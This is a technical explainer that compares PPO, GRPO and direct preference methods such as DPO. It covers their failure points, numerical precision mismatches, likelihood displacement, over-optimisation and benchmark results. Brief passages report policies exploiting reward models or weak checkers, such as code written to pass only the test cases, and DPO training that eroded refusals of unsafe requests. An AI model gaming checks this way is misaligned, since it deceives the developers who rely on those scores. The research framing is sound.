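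The reward model made errors that the policy could exploit. In the Chinese test data, some of its worst mistakes were high scores for long responses with invented facts. In the English data, it gave lower scores to responses that acknowledged a lack of information. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was also a poor guide to its usefulness. Accuracy nearly stopped improving after 200 training steps, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the reward model from that step.

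A reward model can also fail because it learned from responses unlike those it has to judge. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, first trained one on responses from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. It agreed with human labels on 56% of pairs written by the model they wanted to align, barely better than chance. They then sorted their data by task and balanced it for length, but the reward model still mostly favoured longer responses. For summaries, it agreed with people on 72% of pairs where people preferred the longer response and on 34% where they preferred the shorter one.

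Direct methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they train on the same kind of preference data. In Kutalev and Markoff's dataset, the better response was the longer one in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task. DPO would learn from that pattern too. RLVR uses neither a reward model nor preference labels, but a policy can still exploit a weak checker, for example by writing code that handles only the test cases.

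### The critic

PPO's critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, which has only learned to score finished responses.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces a failure to this starting point. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.) The copied critic's errors depend on a token's position, and early tokens get advantages that are too high. The policy therefore drifts towards short responses and stops reasoning at length. Logged response length falls, whereas it rose in Zheng and colleagues' pattern collapse.

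The remedy is to train the critic alone before PPO starts. A fixed policy, such as the SFT model, generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their rewards until its error is low. *VAPO* (2025), a PPO recipe for reasoning models, does the same. Zheng and colleagues had already found that training the critic first made PPO steadier, although their runs converged to similar results whether the critic started from the reward model or the SFT model. They worked with dialogue, where responses are much shorter than a chain of thought, which may be why they didn't see the collapse.

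GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE have no critic, so they can't fail in this way. Direct methods share this advantage with most current RL.

### Reward and advantage scaling

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed scale. Kutalev and Markoff point out that a very good response to one prompt may score 1 while a mediocre response to another scores 100. PPO turns these scores into advantages, so a few extreme values can dominate an update.

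Researchers disagree about whether to normalise rewards or advantages. Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did little, but that also subtracting the mean and clipping the result helped. They recommended doing this to rewards rather than advantages. Kutalev and Markoff normalised rewards with a moving average and standard deviation, and their runs often diverged suddenly. They got much better results by normalising the advantages in each batch.

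Their solution, normalising the advantages, keeps the gradient at about the same size even after the reward has stopped rising, when the gradient's direction is mostly noise. The model then slowly deteriorates unless somebody stops the run or lowers the learning rate. The warning sign is a flat reward curve with a gradient norm that doesn't shrink.

When GRPO uses a learned reward model, dividing by the standard deviation of rewards can magnify meaningless differences between equally good responses. Direct methods avoid this problem because they have no rewards to normalise, although developers still have to choose settings such as β.

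### KL control

Zheng and colleagues compared many ways of restraining the policy and concluded that the KL penalty mattered most. Anthropic had noticed little effect with a coefficient of 0.001, while Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for longer runs. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, could also work, but a 10% change in one threshold made training fail.

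The team combined the most useful measures into a version of PPO called PPO-max, which has normalised and clipped rewards, a KL penalty, a pretrained critic, gradient clipping and an additional loss on pretraining text. PPO-max ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred its responses 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time, and the rest were ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. The team ran most of the comparisons behind this recipe on a subset of their Chinese data and didn't train those models to their best results, so the findings are better evidence about stability than about final quality.

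Drift from the reference model is harder to measure with DPO than with PPO, because PPO already generates the rollouts used to calculate the KL divergence, while DPO would have to generate them separately. KTO estimates a KL divergence during training, but from responses already in its dataset. ORPO and SimPO have no reference model, so neither loss measures drift.

### Generating the rollouts

Generation is often the slowest part of RL, and the time it takes varies from one rollout to the next. *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, Hugging Face's survey of sixteen open-source RL libraries, warns that a handful of slow rollouts can hold up a whole batch and leave hundreds of GPUs idle. Libraries usually address this by running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, with a buffer of rollouts between them. The policy then learns from responses generated by a slightly older version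 of itself, which is another possible source of instability.

Programs also cut off rollouts that reach a maximum length. A reward model then scores an incomplete response, and a checker finds no final answer even if the reasoning was correct. Common signs of this problem are average lengths close to the limit and a growing share of rollouts without an end-of-text token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes one remedy, giving every rollout without that token a fixed low score.

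RL also needs a policy that can already write reasonable responses, because it learns only from the responses that policy generates. When Zheng and colleagues started PPO from a pretrained model without SFT, the model's language ability deteriorated badly.

Offline direct methods generate nothing during training, so slow or truncated rollouts can't affect them. Iterative and online DPO bring generation back.

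### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Most RL systems use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to calculate updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The policy therefore learns from responses that were sampled with slightly different probabilities from those the second program calculates.

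*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether a mismatch between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities can ruin a run on its own. The researchers compared vLLM, a popular generator, with VeXact, which they built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with REINFORCE, changing only the generator. The score on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose to 0.534 with VeXact, but with vLLM it reached 0.293 and then fell to 0.067.

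The two sets of probabilities differed little on average. But for the worst tokens, the log-probabilities differed by about 1, so one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

This failure can be hard to see in the logs. In a GRPO run on a smaller model, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps. Estimates of the KL divergence between the updated policy and the version that generated the rollouts stayed nearly flat, because the trainer had recalculated the old probabilities itself. Logging the gap between the two programs' probabilities is a more direct test. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, saw this gap grow before every collapse. The ratio ρ can also be checked at the first step, when the policy hasn't changed and ρ should average 1. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a troubleshooting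 guide for a different class of generative models, lists an average below 1 at that step as a symptom of mismatched precision.

Qi and colleagues blame the number format. Most training uses bfloat16, in which the next number that can be represented after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, an older format that also takes 16 bits, it is about 1.001. The researchers collected 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. With bfloat16, GRPO's training accuracy peaked at 73% in one library and 84% in another before collapsing. Training accuracy reached 99% with FP16.

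Precision is only part of the explanation. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) used the task of writing shorter responses, which any working algorithm should learn within a few steps. With the generator in bfloat16 and the trainer in the more precise 32-bit format, average length stayed near 100 tokens over 100 steps. It fell from 109 tokens to 20 when the trainer's calculations also used bfloat16, and running both in 32-bit worked too. When the formats differed, PPO's clip, which GRPO shares, counted the rounding difference as a change in the policy and blocked updates for tokens whose probabilities had barely changed. A learning rate ten times higher also solved the problem.

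*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead recommends smaller updates through a learning-rate schedule, and argues that the mismatch changes during training rather than being constant noise. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Hugging Face's run failed to start learning, while the schedule is meant to stop a run from becoming unstable later.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert is either used or skipped, so a tiny rounding difference can send the same token to different experts in the generator and the trainer. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which records the generator's choice of experts and repeats it in the trainer. Another remedy multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's and generator's probabilities for that token. This corrects the bias, but *Rethinking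 Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few tokens with huge ratios can dominate the update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues therefore cap the ratio more tightly for tokens that the model considers likely. This gave the best average result among the corrections they tested on three mixture-of-experts models. In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratios of single tokens and discarding the worst responses came close to matching a run without mismatch.

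Offline direct methods avoid the small rounding differences between generation and training software because a single program calculates every probability in the loss. This is also true of online DPO, where the generator supplies only text. The same differences arise when a DPO-trained model later runs on generation software, but by then they can't affect training.

### Several networks, and PPO on very small models

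PPO's four networks have to fit in memory and work together, so Kutalev and Markoff loaded their SFT model once and built the other three networks from it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. It saves a lot of memory but creates new opportunities for error.

One such error appears in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026). Teams that train models below 500 million parameters often choose SFT or DPO because PPO has a reputation for instability at that size. Haque and colleagues investigated the cause of the instability.

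They took five models, from Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M and two from the SmolLM2 family, and trained each on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text. Each of the fifteen configurations went through SFT on 10,000 examples, reward-model training and 250 steps of PPO. No people labelled the preference pairs. The researchers made rejected responses by cutting a text off mid-sentence, shuffling its sentences or substituting a passage from another example. The experiments took about 16 GPU-hours. They found three failures:

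- **Frozen adapters.** Some software loaded the SFT adapter as non-trainable. PPO generated rollouts and calculated losses as usual, but the policy never changed. Haque and colleagues merged the adapter into the model's weights and attached a new one.
- **Overflowing ratios.** In models below 200 million parameters, bfloat16 arithmetic pushed importance ratios (the ρ in PPO's update) above a million in the first few steps. They switched the whole PPO loop to 32-bit numbers and skipped small batches with an average ratio above 5.
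- **Reward-driven collapse.** Extreme rewards drove the policy towards incoherent text. They normalised and clipped the rewards, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced an invalid number.

With these fixes, all fifteen runs finished. PPO raised the average reward in seven of them and lowered it in eight. Three of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO works at this scale if the SFT model is fluent, with a perplexity below 20, and the reward model can distinguish good text from bad. Every gain above 0.2 points did come from an SFT model below that perplexity threshold. But on news articles, three of the five models met the threshold and none of the five improved, so fluency alone is not enough.

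There is less evidence for the fixes than for the failures. Haque and colleagues tested the fixes on only one configuration, Pythia-70M on children's stories. With the unmodified program, the reward did not change. A version with the adapter unfrozen but no reference model crashed in the first small batch. The version with all the fixes ran to the end, but the reward still fell slightly. These runs show that the fixes together prevent a crash, but not which of them are necessary.

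Their explanation of the second failure also seems incomplete. They attribute the failure to precision lost when subtracting two similar log-probabilities. But bfloat16 numbers near 10 are 0.06 apart, and a ratio of a million requires the log-probabilities to differ by about 14, so something else must have pushed them apart first. The 32-bit fix should also be applied to generation, as Haque and colleagues did, because Hugging Face's experiment failed with a 32-bit trainer and a bfloat16 generator.

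They didn't run DPO for comparison. They argue that methods without an explicit reward model lack a useful diagnostic signal. That is true in principle, but in Zheng and colleagues' experiments the reward kept rising while the policy collapsed.

DPO would avoid the second failure because it passes log-ratios through a sigmoid, whose output can't overflow. The first failure isn't specific to RL. A DPO run that loaded its adapter in the same way wouldn't learn either, but the fault would be easier to spot because the policy would remain identical to the reference model and the loss would stay at exactly 0.693.

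### The failure points, method by method

In the table, "yes" means the failure can occur, and "no" means the method lacks the part that causes it. "Altered" means a related problem takes its place. The columns for direct methods assume offline data.

| Failure point | PPO | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, checker | DPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or unsuitable preference data | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
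| Policy exploits the reward model | yes | yes | altered | altered | altered | altered | altered |
| Critic starts or trains badly | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Badly scaled rewards or advantages | yes | yes | altered | no | no | no | no |
| Policy drifts too far | yes | yes | altered | altered | altered | altered | yes |
| Slow or truncated rollouts | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
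| Generator and trainer disagree | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Importance ratios overflow | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| SFT adapter silently frozen | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Networks needed | 4 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Several of these entries are open to argument.

**Exploitation.** An offline method doesn't generate new text and train on its score, so it can't find and exploit errors in a reward model as PPO does. It can still overfit its preference data, which is why the entry is not "no". A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it covers only what its author thought to test.

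When a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1, their scale is known in advance, but dividing by their standard deviation still changes how much each prompt counts.

As a policy drifts from its starting model during training, it can leave the range where a reward model is reliable. A checker's rewards stay reliable however far the policy drifts, though the policy may still lose other abilities. DPO and KTO limit drift somewhat through β, and ORPO does so through its SFT term, but SimPO's loss has no term that limits it.

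KTO removes the need to generate responses during training. Its reference point is an average over the current policy's responses, but in practice the program estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

**Frozen adapters.** ORPO normally has no earlier SFT stage, so there is no adapter to load and leave frozen by mistake. The other direct methods usually follow an SFT stage, so this mistake could still happen with any of them.

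**Networks.** Without a KL penalty, GRPO with a checker needs one network fewer than DPO usually does.

Much of the case for direct methods was made when RL meant PPO with a learned reward model and a critic. Dropping the critic has since removed the failures it caused, and replacing the reward model with a checker has removed or reduced several more. For problems with checkable answers, the remaining clear advantages of offline direct methods all come from not generating text during training. They have no rollouts to wait for, no separate generation program to keep in sync with the trainer, and no importance ratios to control.

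For requests whose answers no program can check, the fair comparison is between direct methods and GRPO with a reward model. Here, direct methods also spare developers from scaling rewards and guarding against a policy that exploits flaws in its reward model. Neither approach protects against poor preference data.

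## What new failures do direct methods bring?

Offline direct methods generate no text during training, so they never test what the policy would write. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of two recorded responses, which leaves much of the policy's behavior unconstrained.

### Both responses can become less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected one by 11, relative to the reference model. The margin is then 0.8, so the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, even though the chosen response is now about 20 times less likely and the rejected one about 60,000 times less likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, other responses must have gained the probability that these two lost.

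Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. It is harmful only if the probability moves to responses worse than the chosen one. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt at a time. For each prompt, the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

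| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

The harmful cases involve two words with similar meanings, and the model's last layer explains why. It stores a vector for every token and scores each token by multiplying its vector with the model's internal state. A DPO update moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two have in common cancels out. As an invented example, let the vectors be single numbers: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves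 the state by −1 − (−2) = +1. The scores then change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. (Training also changes the vectors themselves, which the example ignores.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), from the model's internal states. They sorted a preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had blamed for the loss, barely predicted it. Pairs with similar meanings are common, which *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes to the way developers now generate preference data.

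Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model rated refusals above compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to favor one refusal over another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on a model's own responses therefore does not prevent the failure if developers collect them only once. An RL run would have generated the compliant answers as they became more likely, and a competent reward model would have scored them low.

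Two remedies worked in this experiment. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of good responses, stopped the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. The filter stopped working when it kept more than about 15% of the data.

A drop in the log-probability of the chosen responses isn't always a fault. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the reference model has usually already been trained to imitate the chosen responses, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In their experiments, the policy improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and got worse only after their probability had fallen a lot.

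The harm therefore depends on where the probability goes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a 410-million-parameter model, the probability moved to outputs the model was already confident about. That may do little damage in open-ended conversation, where many answers are acceptable. Mathematical problems have few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO made mathematical reasoning worse.

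Training that keeps the chosen responses likely can still damage a model's other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight seeds, using a DPO loss with an SFT term. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy at extracting details from financial filings changed by only half a point, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers, while the sorting task required a bare label, which may explain the difference. Yuan ran no version without the SFT term, so the damage could have been worse without it.

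Researchers have proposed many modified losses to counter displacement, but there is little sign that they help in general. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. The alternatives included Cal-DPO and DPOP, both designed to keep chosen responses likely. None of the 19 did significantly better than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The threshold for significance was strict because some differences will look large by chance across 19 comparisons, and ORPO missed it despite scoring 4.1 points above DPO on average. A mathematics test also can't show whether a modified loss protects refusals.

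### The loss does not control unrecorded responses

Under DPO, probability can drift to unwanted responses, even though the method is supposed to inherit a KL penalty from RLHF. The DPO derivation assumes a penalty over all possible responses, but the loss contains only the recorded ones. RLHF estimates the penalty from responses the policy has just generated, so if the policy starts to write something strange, the penalty soon applies to it.

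In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the same DPO loss can be derived from a weaker RLHF objective that penalises drift only on recorded responses. Minimising the loss is therefore just as consistent with this weaker objective, whose solutions can be very different. If some unrecorded response has a reward at least as high as the recorded ones, the weaker objective's best policy cuts every recorded response to at most 37% of its original probability. Most prompts have only two recorded responses, so such an alternative nearly always exists.

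Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, which the reference model considers equally likely. One labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B achieves this, but so does one that puts nearly all of its probability on C, which no labeller has judged.

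They also trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC (an earlier direct method that uses a hinge loss) all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Results varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many policies fit the data equally well. Training on one pair is an extreme case, though. Language models start from a sensible SFT model and train on thousands of pairs, so they have less room to go wrong.

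RL has a coverage problem too, since a reward model can incorrectly score responses unlike those it was trained on. But the policy has to generate a response before RL can reinforce it, so developers can find these errors in the rollouts. Offline DPO doesn't generate responses during training, so developers have to sample from the policy separately to check for problems.

Lambert describes training on other models' responses as one of the main suspected reasons direct methods have a lower performance ceiling than RL. The most direct remedy is online or iterative DPO, which uses fresh responses from the model being trained.

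### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in RLHF by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised policies against the second one, and tracked the gold score. For RL, the gold score followed the formula

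gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, for example, the score rises to 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and is back at zero by 7.4.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this pattern still appears with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the ones in the dataset.

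With all three methods, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with a weak constraint peaked after training on only a quarter of the dataset. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. With 256 posts, the standard error of a single win rate is about three percentage points, so the pattern across many runs is more convincing than any one run. The formula from RLHF fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

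Pipano and colleagues saw a steeper decline when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for longer on similar data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary to the original model's.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

χPO adds a second divergence to the KL penalty. SquaredPO, their own method, gives each response its own β, which grows as the response loses probability. If a chosen response falls to a tenth of its original probability, its β becomes ten times larger. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to do so in every later one, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

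The table is better evidence for SquaredPO's stability than for its quality. Its best result was no better than DPO's after one epoch, so stopping DPO early would have worked just as well. The team used a β of 0.01, which allows a lot of drift, and standard DPO settings for both methods. A larger β might have helped DPO, and settings chosen for SquaredPO might have improved its results.

Training logs are little help in deciding when to stop training early. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the loss and the win rate. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward didn't predict the win rate any better. In RL, a reward that keeps rising can mislead developers in much the same way. With either method, someone has to sample responses during training and judge them independently.

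### Responses grow longer

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so length directly affects DPO's margin. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in both responses, and the chosen response has 300 tokens while the rejected response has 100. The log-ratios are 3 and 1. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.2, and the loss falls even though the policy has learned nothing about quality. If the loss divides each log-ratio by the response's number of tokens, both become 0.01 and the margin is zero.

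Preference data often favours longer responses, so a policy can lower its loss by learning to write longer ones. According to Rafailov and colleagues, an earlier study found that responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, long after their quality had stopped improving. In their own analysis, a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better for policies that had to stay close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little capacity to change learns the simplest pattern in the data first.

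The obvious remedy for length bias is to remove length from the loss. SimPO averages over tokens, as do some versions of DPO. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) instead compares equal numbers of tokens sampled from the two responses. Its results still depended on β. Scores on a truthfulness test fell as β rose, while scores on a general chat benchmark peaked at a middle value of 0.3.

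A length penalty doesn't prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added one to DPO, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still deteriorated as it moved further from the reference model, possibly more than before. Changing the loss also can't correct the labels. If labellers prefer longer answers because they are longer, a length-normalised method will still learn to imitate whatever else long answers have in common. Yuan's model, trained with a length-normalised loss, still lost much of its ability to reply with a single label.

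SimPO's results in Li's comparison are hard to interpret. On GSM8K it was 11.5 points worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, the only significant difference among the 19 alternatives, but two points better at 7 billion. SimPO both normalises for length and drops the reference model, so length normalisation may not be responsible for either result. Li's settings may also have handicapped SimPO, because with a β of 0.1, a lead of 0.3 in average log-probability adds only 0.03 towards a required margin of 0.5.

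RL pipelines have the same problem when a reward model learns to favour long responses, but developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### Noisy, near-tied and one-sided labels

Preference labels are partly random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores one point lower than another is still preferred 27% of the time. Most responses appear in the dataset only once, so there are no repeated comparisons to average out this noise.

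Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved that a single unlucky label can make a policy substantially worse. Their example has three possible responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. The best one appears often in the data and a poor one hardly ever. There is at least a 9.9% chance that the poor response wins its comparison and training makes it much too likely. The average reward then ends up more than 0.15 below the best achievable. The proof covers DPO, IPO and SimPO, as well as χPO for small values of β. Keeping the policy close to the reference model does not prevent the error.

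Training can also damage a policy that was already the best possible if a good response is rare in the data and loses its comparisons by chance. An SFT term doesn't help, because the good response appears in the data only as a rejected one.

These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. A reward model trained on the same pairs could learn the same accidental preference, so RLHF is also vulnerable. Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER-DL, a method that gives less weight to poorly covered responses and gradually softens labels that look untrustworthy. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline.

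Near-ties are a milder problem. When two responses are about equally good, the two possible labels are almost equally likely. The updates would cancel out over many labels, but they can't when each pair has only one. DPO doesn't account for how strong a preference was, so at the start of training it gives a near-tie the same weight as an obvious choice.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that DPO's average update for a prompt is limited when the prompt has low preference variance. To measure this variance, they sampled several responses to each prompt, used a reward model to predict which would win each comparison, and calculated how much the predictions varied. "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because all the answers are similar, while "How to hack a computer?" has a high one. In one experiment, training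 on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full dataset. Selecting prompts this way requires a reward model, although one with a billion parameters was good enough. RL has a similar weakness, since prompts whose responses all earn about the same reward contribute little to training.

The last problem, which IPO was designed to address, is that DPO keeps widening the margin between the two responses when each pair has a single label. A Bradley-Terry reward model would also push its scores apart on such data, but the RL stage then applies its KL penalty separately.

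The evidence only partly supports IPO. In the over-optimisation experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β and deteriorated less. It doesn't prevent displacement, because its loss also depends only on the gap. Razin and colleagues found similar falls in the chosen word's probability when they repeated their one-word experiments with IPO. IPO also didn't consistently improve accuracy. In Li's main comparison on GSM8K, it scored 52.2% to DPO's 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 81.4% to DPO's 83.9% at 7 billion.

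### No ready-made scorer

After training, a team can still use a reward model to pick the best of several outputs, filter new training data, or check whether a later version of the policy has got worse. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model. The team can score responses with DPO's implicit reward instead if it keeps the reference model and runs both that model and the policy on every response.

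*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the dataset they had trained on, neither kind was better overall, and the explicit reward model did better in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit one was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate in the worst case.

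That small difference had a larger effect when Lin and colleagues used the scorers to label data for iterative DPO. Their starting model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. One round of ordinary DPO raised this to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the data, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used.

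One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same model must be able to write good responses as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disproved this with a puzzle in which finding a solution is much harder than checking one. The task was to find a route through a graph that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, even though the same network couldn't produce a single valid route.

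Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation, which is similar for two sentences with the same meaning. The implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of particular tokens, so training it to favor one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and can lower it. Tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters fit this explanation. The explicit reward models performed better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. When the researchers switched from general chat to mathematics and code, the implicit rewards performed as well or better.

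An implicit reward may therefore be good enough for ranking responses written in a familiar style. It is a poor way to detect drift, because it is computed from the policy being checked and its accuracy doesn't track the quality of that policy's responses. A team that needs an independent scorer can train a reward model on the same preference pairs, which adds a supervised training run but no RL.

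## Do direct methods produce models as good as reinforcement learning does?

Well-tuned RL usually produces a somewhat better model than offline DPO. The difference is modest in conversation but can be very large in programming. Training DPO on new responses from the current policy removes much of the difference in conversation. Some open models are now trained with both DPO and RL, one after the other.

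### The first comparisons with PPO

The results in the first DPO paper favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. The dialogue test had no strong PPO model to compare against, because the researchers found no prompt or sampling setting with which a publicly available one beat the plain pretrained model.

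A weak PPO baseline makes DPO look better by comparison, and PPO can be weak for many reasons. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noticed that DPO led on academic benchmarks while the most successful products, such as ChatGPT, had used RL with a reward model, so they looked for the settings PPO needs to perform well.

Poor settings hurt PPO much more in code than in dialogue. On the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered the share that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought this back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. In dialogue, the same three changes raised the average score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

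The table compares their tuned PPO with DPO. In iterative DPO, most of the pairs consisted of the policy's own responses. A reward model labelled the pairs for dialogue and safety, while the labels for code came from test results. The dialogue and safety models are 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the code model is the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama.

| Task | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
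|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the safety prompts | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, harder competition problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

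When GPT-4 judged the dialogue models' responses head to head, PPO's won 42% of the comparisons, offline DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

The DPO model's score of zero on CodeContests suggests that the model was broken. After one pass through the data, it was writing meaningless fragments of code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which may have looked little like the model's own programs. Xu and colleagues studied PPO's settings closely, but for DPO they mainly varied the data and the starting model. A larger β or a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse.

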